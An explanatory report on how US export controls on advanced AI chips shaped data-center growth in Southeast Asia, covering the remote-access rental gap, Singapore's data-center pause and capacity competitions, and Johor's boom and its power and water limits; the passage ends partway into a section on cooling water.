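# Southeast Asian data centers between US chips and Chinese customers

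## Chips, data centers and the difference between buying and renting

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell its fastest AI chips to China. Since then, companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have filled data centers with these chips, and some rent the computing power to Chinese customers. Until November 2026 US law did not restrict most of these rentals. A Chinese company that wanted to own advanced AI chips in Malaysia needed a US license, which from late 2023 the US government would refuse by default. But the company could rent time on identical chips from a Malaysian or American owner, usually without anyone applying for a license.

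An advanced AI chip is a data-center processor fast enough that selling it to some buyers requires a US license. Examples include the H100 and B200 from the American company Nvidia. Developers link thousands of these chips to train an AI model, which means running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its answers. They also need chips to run the finished model for users.

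### The parties in a data center

An AI data center is a building full of servers, plus the equipment that powers and cools them. A typical server holds eight advanced AI chips alongside ordinary processors and memory, and fast cables join the servers into a cluster that can work on a single job. Electricity usually limits a data center's size, so the industry measures data centers in megawatts. One H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to about 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling.

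Several companies stand between the chip and the person using it. Nvidia designs the chip and pays a contract manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, to make it. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds the chips into servers. The buyer of those servers may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) or a compute-rental firm, which owns AI servers and sells time on them. Compute-rental firms often have no building of their own, so they place their servers with an operator, which runs the data center and supplies its power and cooling. The operator may know little about what its tenants' machines are doing. The customer logs in remotely. One company can fill several of these roles. A hyperscaler may own both the building and the servers, and a large Chinese company may put its own servers in an operator's building and use them itself.

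So a Chinese company has two ways to use a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore:

> Buying: chip designer → server maker → Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary → operator's building in Johor
>
> Renting: chip designer → server maker → Malaysian compute-rental firm → operator's building in Johor ⇄ Chinese company in Shanghai

The single arrows show sales and deliveries of hardware. The double arrow at the end of the second line shows only data, with a payment going the other way. The company in Shanghai sends its program and training data to Johor, where servers train the model and send it back as a file. The company never owns the chip, and no chip enters China. This is called remote access, which means using chips over a network, usually as a paying customer, without owning or holding them.

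### How the US measures a chip

US rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step in AI computing, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations, so a maker's advertised figure usually includes the 2 already. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so multiplying speed by bit length makes the different modes roughly comparable. If the results still differ, the highest one counts.

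Nvidia rates the fastest version of its H100 chip, for example, at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and 1,980 × 8 gives the same TPP. Nvidia also publishes figures twice as high in its brochures, which assume that the chip can skip many zeros in the data, but the rule excludes that shortcut.

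The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits, which meets the threshold exactly. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold. A second test, which divides TPP by the chip's area, covers smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. A lower tier covers some slower data-center chips.

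### The controls from 2022 to mid-2026

BIS issued the first controls on October 7, 2022. They required a license to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China, citing China's military modernization and high-tech surveillance. The controls covered Nvidia's chips even though they were made in Taiwan, because the US also claims authority over certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology or software. Their weakness was that they depended on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could have its subsidiary in Malaysia buy chips and keep them there.

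The headquarters rule, in force since November 17, 2023, closed that route. It requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company, wherever it operates, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. For foreign-made chips, the rule applies whether the Chinese-headquartered company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. BIS said it wanted to stop such companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to keep training their models. It gave the example of a cloud provider with headquarters in China and servers abroad.

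This part of the rule originally applied only if the supplier had "knowledge" that the chip was destined for such a company. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS greatly expanded its controls. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in any country. BIS justified the rule partly by citing credible public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries that required no license. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes three tiers of countries. The first was exempt, the second had a presumption of approval, and the third, for China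 and similar destinations, had a presumption of denial. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were all in the middle tier. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, lists exceptions for limited amounts of computing power and for approved companies, which could build data centers abroad without a new license each time.

The rule would have given Washington a say over nearly every large cluster in Southeast Asia, regardless of who owned it. But on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused trouble later.

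The next change, in January 2026, loosened the controls on China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some license applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies, but the newer B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, does not. The exporter must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country. The applicant must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, and the recipient must screen its customers to prevent prohibited parties from gaining remote access.

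This easing applied only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere else. A Chinese company might now get a license to install H200s in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Johor would still expect a refusal for the same chips. The easing therefore gave Chinese companies no new way to own chips in Southeast Asia.

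By then some exporters had begun to doubt whether the headquarters rule still applied, because of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), in January 2025 BIS had moved the headquarters requirement for the fastest class of chips from its original place in the regulations into the new worldwide requirement. Four months later BIS said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Read literally, that statement could mean that BIS was not enforcing the headquarters requirement for those chips either, although the requirement plainly still applied to the slower class, for which BIS had not moved it.

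On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement was still in force. Because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover sales to Chinese-headquartered companies. Hogan Lovells points out that moving the requirement within the regulations also made it subject to strict liability, so BIS can now penalize a supplier of the fastest chips who did not know that the buyer's ultimate parent was Chinese. That gives sellers a much stronger reason to check who owns a customer in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore.

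The guidance was less strict about chips already in place. BIS told "bona fide operators of data centers" that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips. In June 2026, the position for four possible deals was as follows.

| Deal | License needed? | Treatment of an application |
|---|---|---|
| H200s from the US to a Chinese company in China | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
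| B200s to a Chinese company in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Either chip to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Either chip to a Malaysian-owned firm that rents computing power to that company | None that BIS enforced | No application |

### Why renting stayed open

The last row of the table goes back to a letter from January 2009, when cloud computing was new. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told an inquirer that selling computing capacity over the internet did not count as exporting, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Computing capacity was a service, and the export regulations did not cover it.

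Two further answers in the letter matter for Chinese customers. The provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter if a foreign customer sent the results of its computing to another country, because the customer got the main benefit from sending them. For an AI cluster, this means a customer could send a trained model from Johor to Shanghai without making the servers' owner an exporter.

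A provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions was still exporting those. Americans also needed a license for any service that they knew would directly assist with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and Treasury sanctions applied separately. None of these rules restricted an ordinary Chinese technology company training a chatbot. BIS took the same position in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with customers who send data to software on a provider's server and get processed data back without downloading the software.

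The 2023 headquarters rule did not change this reasoning, because it applies when a chip is destined for a company headquartered in China. If a Malaysian firm buys servers and installs them in Johor, the purchaser and the owner are both Malaysian, and the Chinese customer later signs a service contract. BIS can attach conditions on remote users to a license, as it did in January 2026 for sales to China, but a seller needed no license to supply a Malaysian-owned firm. The law firm Wiley also concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips themselves would need a license.

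The limits of that permission are uncertain. The person who wrote to BIS in 2008 described loosely connected machines, many users, and a provider that couldn't see what ran on them, and BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. A Chinese company that leases an entire cluster for years, perhaps one the owner bought with that tenant in mind, doesn't fit that description well. Such a tenant is arguably the real end user of the chips from the day of the sale, in which case the headquarters rule would apply again. On the other hand, BIS knew in 2023 that Chinese companies were training models abroad, and it wrote a rule about this that was directed at companies acquiring the chips. The second argument seems stronger for ordinary rentals, but the two are much more evenly matched for a cluster built around one Chinese tenant.

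BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is the first to require a license where a data center will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also contains statements about the legal status of earlier deployments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those statements "contestable". Yet the rule also describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not cover renting.

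### Why Southeast Asia

The region had practical advantages for this trade. Many of Asia's submarine cables land in Singapore, which is in the same time zone as Beijing. Johor, across a narrow strait, could use those connections and offered land at a fraction of Singapore's prices. Countries in the region also trade heavily with both the United States and China and have avoided taking sides, so an American chip supplier and a Chinese customer could both do business there. Until November 2026, US law also allowed a company without Chinese ownership to bring advanced AI chips into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand without a license, except under the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody enforced.

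## Singapore's pause on new data centers and its end

Singapore was Southeast Asia's main data-center hub long before the AI boom. In 2019 its government stopped providing land for new data centers, and many of the servers now in Johor might otherwise have gone to Singapore. Since 2022 the government has awarded small amounts of new capacity through competitions in which most applicants lose.

### Why Singapore stopped

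The government imposed the pause through its control of land, most of which belongs to the state. The Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) told parliament in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) that the government had stopped releasing state land for data centers and halted new data-center projects on existing state land. The government had told the industry about this in 2019. Companies that already had approval could still build, according to *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*, an article in the trade publication DatacenterDynamics.

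MTI attributed the pause to the speed of growth. In five years the government had approved 14 data centers on industrial state land, with a combined IT capacity (the power available to servers) of 768 megawatts, up from 12 with 307 megawatts in the five years before. If the newer group's servers ran at full power all year, they would use about 6.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with the 2.75 terawatt-hours that all of Singapore's data centers used in 2019. Servers rarely run at full power all year, but the approvals still implied a steep rise in demand.

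Data centers used 5.3% of Singapore's electricity in 2019 and about 7% in 2020, after the pause had started, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information, or MCI (2021). Accounts of the pause, including Fortune (2025), often date the 7% share a year too early, to when the pause began.

New data centers also made it harder for the government to meet its climate targets. Singapore aims for its emissions to peak in 2028 and reach net zero by 2050, but it generates most of its electricity from natural gas and has little room for cleaner sources. w.media's *Why Singapore is building data centers on Jurong Island* (2026) reports that even on the most optimistic estimate, solar panels would supply less than 7% of the country's energy needs in 2030.

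### Capacity by competition

In January 2022 MTI told parliament that the review was complete and that the government would be "more selective" about new data centers. That July the Economic Development Board (EDB), which courts foreign investors, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and digital services, opened a pilot competition for shares of a fixed amount of power capacity. They judged each bid on its energy efficiency, its value to Singapore as a connectivity hub and its wider economic benefits.

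The main efficiency test uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its IT equipment. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) gives a limit of 1.3 at full load. A site whose IT equipment draws 10 megawatts could therefore draw at most 13 megawatts in total, leaving 3 for cooling and everything else. On the economic side, applicants had to state how much they would invest and could offer extra activities such as research and product development.

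The agencies have now held two rounds, each of which drew more than 20 proposals.

| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Provisional awards | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Highest PUE allowed | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green energy | A plan, with no fixed share | At least 50% of power |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |

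Chinese companies were involved in two of the four pilot awards, which came nine months after the first US chip controls. One went to GDS, a Shanghai operator, and the other to a joint bid by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the Australian operator AirTrunk. No Chinese company won in the second round, which selected two American and two Singaporean companies. But neither round's published criteria restricted the nationality of operators or their customers, and the second-round winners may still rent space to Chinese tenants.

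The pilot capacity has been slow to arrive. DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, broke ground on its site in July 2025, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* (2025). Equinix expects to open its 20-megawatt building in early 2027, more than four years after the pilot call closed.

Singapore released its Green Data Centre Roadmap in May 2024, between the two rounds. It promised at least 300 megawatts of additional capacity within a few years, and another 200 for operators that used green energy. Existing capacity was 1.4 gigawatts, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third*. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) doubted that the additions would be enough to bring large projects back. IMDA replied that the 300 megawatts were a base for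 experimenting with efficiency and green energy, and that Singapore remained attractive as a business and digital hub. For comparison, a single operator had already announced a 150-megawatt campus in Johor.

When the agencies announced the pilot winners in *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023), they hoped to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but the next awards came 37 months later.

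The second call was much stricter about energy. According to EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), at least half of a winner's power must come from approved sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia, fuel cells with carbon capture, or solar panels built into or mounted on walls. Each winner received 50 megawatts, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). All four must build on Jurong Island, an industrial island off the southwest coast where Singapore has its refineries and chemical plants.

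The state has set aside 20 hectares there for a data-center park of up to 700 megawatts, so the August awards leave room for about 500 megawatts more. The island already has shared utilities such as seawater cooling, and the government hopes that data centers will become early large buyers of fuels like hydrogen. Producers of those fuels won't invest until they have customers, who won't commit until supply is reliable. w.media expects the green-energy requirement to raise costs in a location that is already among the world's most expensive. The winners are also taking a risk because these fuels are not yet sold cheaply in large quantities.

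Singapore's official total can overstate how much data center capacity is running. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*, reports a figure of more than 1.6 gigawatts, but this includes the 200 megawatts that the agencies awarded only in August. In May 2026 the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated installed capacity at about 1.0 gigawatt, according to Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*.

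Data center capacity has remained scarce since the formal pause ended in 2022. The government has awarded about 280 megawatts through the two calls in the seven years since 2019, or 40 a year. Before that, it was approving about 150 a year. EDB and IMDA will consider whether to hold a third call in 18 to 24 months. A law that parliament passed in October 2026 lets the government turn winners' promises about investment and green energy into enforceable license conditions.

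### Did the pause create Johor's boom?

Many accounts attribute Johor's rise to the pause. For example, the law firm White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia's data centre boom?* describes Johor as capturing growth that "would otherwise have remained in Singapore".

Nearly all of the growth in Johor's data center capacity came after Singapore had started accepting applications for new data centers again. Johor had only 10 megawatts of operating capacity in 2021, two years into the pause, and more than 900 at the end of 2025, according to figures from the research firm DC Byte in Kontinentalist's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*.

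Part of the explanation is that data centers take time to plan and build. GDS announced in July 2021, during the pause, that it would buy land in Johor, and it expected to finish the first phase in early 2024. The other part is how little capacity Singapore released afterward. At its earlier pace of about 150 megawatts a year, Singapore would have approved roughly 900 from 2020 to 2025, but it awarded only 80. The shortfall is close to Johor's entire growth in that period. Displaced demand could therefore have been large enough to account for that growth, although the same projects didn't necessarily move to Johor, since some customers there would never have paid Singapore's prices.

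Land was more expensive in Singapore than in Johor. Cushman & Wakefield's *Average construction cost increase of 4.9% across Asia Pacific key markets* (2023) put suburban industrial land in Singapore at $11,573 per square meter, the highest price among the cities it compared. Lim, in *Johor's data centre boom*, gives $624 for Johor, about one-eighteenth as much, although she describes both numbers as construction costs. The cost of building the data center itself differed much less, at $11.23 million per megawatt in Singapore and $8.53 million in Malaysia. Singapore also saves land by building upward. The Jurong Island plan allows up to 35 megawatts per hectare, while the Johor campus of Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore operator, has about 5.

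Power is cheaper in Johor too, though the gap narrowed in July 2025, when a new tariff raised electricity costs for large data centers there by 10% to 15%. A director at a credit-rating firm told the Malaysian property site EdgeProp in 2026 that running a data center in Johor was still much cheaper than in Singapore, but that cost was not the main factor in choosing a location. That fits Johor's history, since its land was also cheap before 2019 and hardly anyone built data centers on it.

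Operators gave several reasons. GDS's chief executive cited Chinese customers who saw potential in Malaysia and the wider region. DatacenterDynamics' *GDS to build 54MW data center in Johor, Malaysia* reports that the company also expected its Johor site to sell well, especially to existing Chinese customers who wanted to expand in Malaysia and Singapore, because new capacity in the region was scarce. Asher Ling of Princeton Digital told Lim that his company built so quickly because of both the pause and the surge in demand for AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The company drove the first pile in July 2023 and opened the first 60 megawatts a year later.

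The early tenants are also consistent with a spillover from Singapore. Johor had about 200 megawatts in operation in late 2023, and an analyst at Cushman & Wakefield told Lim that ByteDance and Sea, a Singapore internet group, had taken most of it. Both already had large operations in Singapore. But the US chip controls gave ByteDance another reason to look for computing power outside China. An article in Fulcrum, a commentary site run by a Singapore research institute, also attributes part of Johor's growth to tension between the US and China, which it says led companies to look for neutral locations.

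The Indonesian island of Batam, like Johor, is close to Singapore and has cheaper land, and the pause gave operators the same reason to go there. Princeton Digital bought land in both places. By July 2024 it had opened its first building in Johor, while its plots in Batam stood empty. Kontinentalist reports that an operator with land in both places started in Johor because approvals came faster. Malaysia also offered generous tax exemptions, and in 2023 its state-owned power company introduced a faster way for data centers to get a grid connection.

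The pause therefore explains why operators began looking just outside Singapore, but not why they chose Johor over Batam or why they built so much. Malaysian policy accounts for much of the choice of Johor. AI accounts for much of the scale, and Singapore's continued rationing also contributed. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) traces events from 2017 to 2026 and reaches a similar view, attributing the boom to outside events driven by AI and to Malaysia's response to them. If Singapore had never stopped approvals, Johor would probably have started later and smaller. It would still have attracted large AI clusters, because a single cluster can now need more power than Singapore awarded in its entire second round.

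### What stayed in Singapore

Singapore kept the work that has to be close to its banks and cables. Customers who can't tolerate delays, such as financial firms, still pay to have their servers in the city. Training an AI model needs much more space and power, but a small delay matters less, so this work is easy to move to Johor. DC Byte, in its *Singapore Data Centre Market Snapshot*, expects this division to last and thinks work is unlikely to move back from Johor or Indonesia's Riau Islands, which include Batam.

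EDB and IMDA have encouraged the division, choosing the pilot winners partly for proposals to increase submarine-cable capacity and link Singapore data centers with others abroad. DayOne describes its new Singapore site as the anchor of a strategy that also covers Johor and the Riau Islands. A customer can connect to its bank, its cloud provider and an international cable in Singapore while keeping most of its servers across the strait.

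Much of the money and management is also in Singapore. Princeton Digital runs its regional business from there, with backing from the American investor Warburg Pincus, a Canadian pension fund and an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. The data-center arm of Singtel, Singapore's largest telecommunications company, is building in Johor with a Malaysian partner, and the American investment firm KKR bought 20% of that business in 2023 for 1.1 billion Singapore dollars. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*, calls Singapore the "square mile" of data-center finance, after London's financial district. Nvidia also invoices many chip sales to Singapore even when the chips go elsewhere.

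A cluster in Johor may therefore have an owner, lenders and a rental contract in Singapore, which gives Singapore's authorities some influence over servers outside their territory. This arrangement can also make the chips' real user harder to identify from the sales documents.

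## Johor's growth and its limits in power, water and land

Johor's data-center capacity grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 1,110 in August 2026, according to Knight Frank figures cited in *Johor's data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (Mustaffa, 2026). Knight Frank, a property consultancy, ranks the state third in Asia-Pacific, after Tokyo and Singapore. But Johor may already have passed Singapore, where Moody's put installed capacity at about 1,000 megawatts in May.

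The boom has started to meet resistance. State officials now reject some types of data center project because of the water they would use. In 2026, residents of southern Johor held Malaysia's first protests against a data center.

### Operating, committed and planned capacity

Published figures for data center capacity range from about 1,000 megawatts for Johor to more than 20,000 for Malaysia, mainly because they measure different things. Operating capacity is the power that data centers can use now. Committed capacity is under construction or covered by supply contracts, and planned capacity has only been announced or applied for by a developer.

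Knight Frank's 1,110 megawatts is operating capacity, measured as "live IT load", which excludes cooling. Compared with the totals for late 2023 and the end of 2025, it implies that Johor has been adding roughly 300 to 350 megawatts a year, although the figures come from different firms. Singapore has awarded less than that in total since 2019. The tracking website Baxtel lists 31 operating facilities in Johor, which would average about 36 megawatts each.

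Bank loans give a rough idea of committed capacity. In October 2026, seven banks provided another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for DayOne's Johor sites, doubling the company's financing there to 30 billion ringgit (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). At the 2023 Malaysian building cost of about $8.5 million per megawatt, the full 30 billion would pay for about 860 megawatts. The actual capacity could be lower because building costs have probably risen since 2023, or higher because loans usually cover only part of a project.

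Planned capacity is the least certain. Invest Johor, the state's investment agency, counts 65 projects "in various stages of approval", but many may never open. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reports that the market research firm Arizton sees a pipeline of 6,000 megawatts across Southeast Asia, led by Malaysia. That is four times the region's current operating capacity.

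Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, told reporters on November 4, 2026, that the country has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). That averages about 200 megawatts each, more than five times the average for Johor's operating facilities.

The minister's total of 23,500 megawatts can't describe current use, because it exceeds the 22,500 megawatts that the energy ministry expects the whole country to need in 2027. The ministry expects data centers to account for 11% of demand in 2027 and 21% of a much larger total in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). Those percentages work out to about 2,500 megawatts in 2027 and 10,500 in 2050, so even the 2050 forecast is less than half of the minister's total. That total is most likely the sum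 of what every operator could draw if it finished and filled all its buildings.

| Capacity or demand | Place and date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,110 MW | Johor, August 2026 | Operating capacity for servers |
| About 2,500 MW | Malaysia, 2027 | Data-center demand implied by the ministry's forecast |
| 6,000 MW | Southeast Asia, August 2026 | Arizton's pipeline of future projects |
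| About 10,500 MW | Malaysia, 2050 | Data-center demand implied by the ministry's forecast |
| 23,500 MW | Malaysia, November 2026 | Combined maximum demand of 117 data centers |

Investment totals also mix building work with plans. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-center and cloud investment in 86 projects, or 35.2% of all the investment it approved. In the whole of 2025, it approved 426.7 billion ringgit across all sectors, according to *Malaysia Records Historic RM426.7 Billion in Approved Investments for 2025* by the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), the federal agency that promotes investment. Information and communication made up 152.9 billion ringgit of that total, mostly for AI, data centers and cloud computing, according to The Star's *Malaysia breaks investment record with RM426.7 bil in 2025,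 up 11% year-on-year* (2026). An approval doesn't oblige a company to spend the money, and a large campus can take years to build.

### The main sites

Many of the largest sites are in Iskandar Puteri and Kulai. Iskandar Puteri, on the coast facing Singapore, has DayOne's first Johor campus and many smaller facilities among new housing estates. Kulai is farther inland and has more open land. Princeton Digital built its 150-megawatt campus there, in the Sedenak industrial park.

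The operators come from several countries. TM Nxera, a joint venture between Telekom Malaysia and Singtel's data-center business, has a 64-megawatt site in Iskandar Puteri. ZDATA of China, NTT of Japan and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, also have projects in the state. Gulf Times' *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the investment Johor gained from Singapore's pause at $35 billion, with money from both American and Chinese technology companies.

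### From megawatts to chips

A data center with a 100-megawatt supply can run roughly 38,000 of Nvidia's B200-generation chips. The estimate has four steps:

1. Cooling and other building equipment use part of the supply. With a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, the limit in Singapore's pilot competition, 100 ÷ 1.3 leaves about 77 megawatts for IT equipment.
2. Storage, network switches and ordinary servers might take 10% of that, which leaves about 69 megawatts for AI racks.
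3. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 of these chips and needs about 130 kilowatts, so 69 megawatts can run about 530 racks.
4. 530 racks × 72 chips comes to about 38,000 chips.

A less efficient building would hold fewer. If power usage effectiveness were 1.5, the same supply would run about 33,000 chips.

The amount of computing power a data center gets from its electricity also depends on the type of chip. A rack of four H100 servers holds 32 chips and draws about 40 kilowatts, so the same 69 megawatts would run about 55,000 H100s. It would run fewer B200s, but they would provide nearly 60% more computing power because each is more than twice as fast by total processing performance, the US measure. Johor can therefore gain computing power without using more electricity whenever a tenant replaces old chips with new ones.

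Johor's 1,110 megawatts could power about 550,000 B200-generation chips if the state's data centers held nothing else. The real number must be lower, because some facilities run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping.

### Power

Tenaga Nasional, the national electricity company, runs the grid in Peninsular Malaysia. A data center operator that needs a large supply signs an agreement with Tenaga for a maximum demand in megawatts, and Tenaga plans its lines and substations around that amount. The operator seldom needs all of it at first because tenants install their servers in stages. A campus with a 200-megawatt agreement might draw 60 megawatts for its first year or two.

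Some operators may also reserve more power than they expect to need soon. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed for large amounts of power to lock in the price before AI demand arrived. He said they set aside half of it for Chinese clients, and that the profit could exceed the penalty for leaving power unused. This is one unnamed person's account, but it would help explain why the minister's total so far exceeds the ministry's forecast.

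If Tenaga builds lines for reserved power that data centers never use, others may have to pay for them, but if it doesn't build and the demand does come, data centers will compete with factories and households for power. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system* reports that some operators make only short commitments, which could make it harder to recover the cost of new power plants and grid works. The US rule of November 2026 increases this risk because operators that reserved power for Chinese clients may now lose those clients.

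The July 2025 electricity tariff increase made large data centers bear more of the cost. The government also plans to create a separate wholesale electricity market for very large users by 2029 or 2030, according to Zulkifli (2026), *Malaysia bakal rangka pasaran elektrik khas pusat data menjelang 2029*. Its stated purpose is to protect supply for households and factories. A separate market could stop data centers from bidding up other customers' prices, but it would not by itself add power or relieve crowded substations.

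#### How much the data centers use

Data centers used an average of 7% of Malaysia's electricity in 2026 and a record 9.3% in the second week of August, according to the Reuters report *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (AsiaOne, 2026). The head of the Energy Commission, which regulates the sector, blamed hot weather, which makes cooling systems work harder. The same weather also reduced the electricity supply by leaving the country's hydroelectric dams very low.

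Forecasters expect the share to grow, but they disagree about how much:

- The research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centers alone to need 18% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity by 2031, up from 6% in 2026.
- An Energy Commission official said that data centers could reach as much as 31% of the peninsula's demand by 2035.
- The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects them to make up about 40% of demand within Johor by 2035, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*.
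- The energy ministry's forecast for the whole country is 21% by 2050.

Some of these forecasts are hard to reconcile. If BMI and Wood Mackenzie were both right, Johor, with about 15% of the peninsula's people, would use close to half of its electricity. Wood Mackenzie must therefore expect much less data-center growth than BMI does. The ministry's forecast is also low compared with the Energy Commission's, although the Commission's 31% is an upper limit.

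BMI's forecast of 30 terawatt-hours a year equals an average draw of about 3,400 megawatts. To reach that by 2031, Johor would have to roughly triple its data-center load in five years. Construction would have to speed up, since another five years at 350 megawatts a year would bring the state to only about 2,900 megawatts of server capacity, and servers rarely use all the power available to them. BMI's forecast is better read as a high case than as the most likely result.

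#### Gas, coal and the grid

Malaysia will meet much of the new demand with gas. The economy minister, Akmal Nasir, said in September 2026 that the country must add 9 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity by 2032, partly because it is closing all its coal plants by 2044. No new gas plants will open in 2026 or 2027, so the Energy Commission plans to get more power from existing ones. Nuclear power would arrive in 2040 at the earliest.

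Domestic gas gives Malaysia an advantage while the war in Iran restricts imports of liquefied natural gas to the region. But Peninsular Malaysia has little access to the hydropower of Sarawak, a Malaysian state on Borneo. BMI forecasts that data centers in Johor will take more than 90% of the net increase in the peninsula's generation between 2026 and 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That would leave little of the increase for new factories, air conditioners and electric cars.

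Several operators say they rely on cleaner sources. Bridge Data Centres told Reuters that solar supplies more than half of the power for its Johor operations, and ZDATA said it was finalizing a renewable-energy deal with Tenaga. However, an operator can buy enough solar energy over a year to match half of its use and still depend on gas and coal plants at night, when its data centers keep running.

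Malaysia doesn't appear to face a general power shortage soon. Zulkifli (2026) reports an assurance in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* that supply will be sufficient for the next two years. Gary Goh of Sprint DC Consulting told Reuters that the surge was "entirely within grid planning parameters". These statements are compatible with BMI's warning, which is mainly about later years and the local grid.

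The local grid is probably the tighter limit for now. BMI expects grid connections to be a bigger bottleneck than power plants, as substations and lines around the main data-center areas fill up. Tenaga plans to invest 43 billion ringgit in its grid, but major projects usually take five to ten years. Princeton Digital opened its first Johor building in about one. Natazha Harris, chief executive of Invest Johor, told Mustaffa that the electricity and water companies had master plans for 2030 or 2035 and have had to bring the work forward. A new campus may therefore have a finished building and paying tenants before it has its full power supply.

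### Water

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Evaporation is often the method that uses the least electricity. Warm water flows through a tower, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest, and the operator must replace the water that is lost. Alternatively, machines can pass the heat to the outside air through a sealed circuit, which loses almost no water but usually needs more electricity, especially in a hot climate like Johor's.

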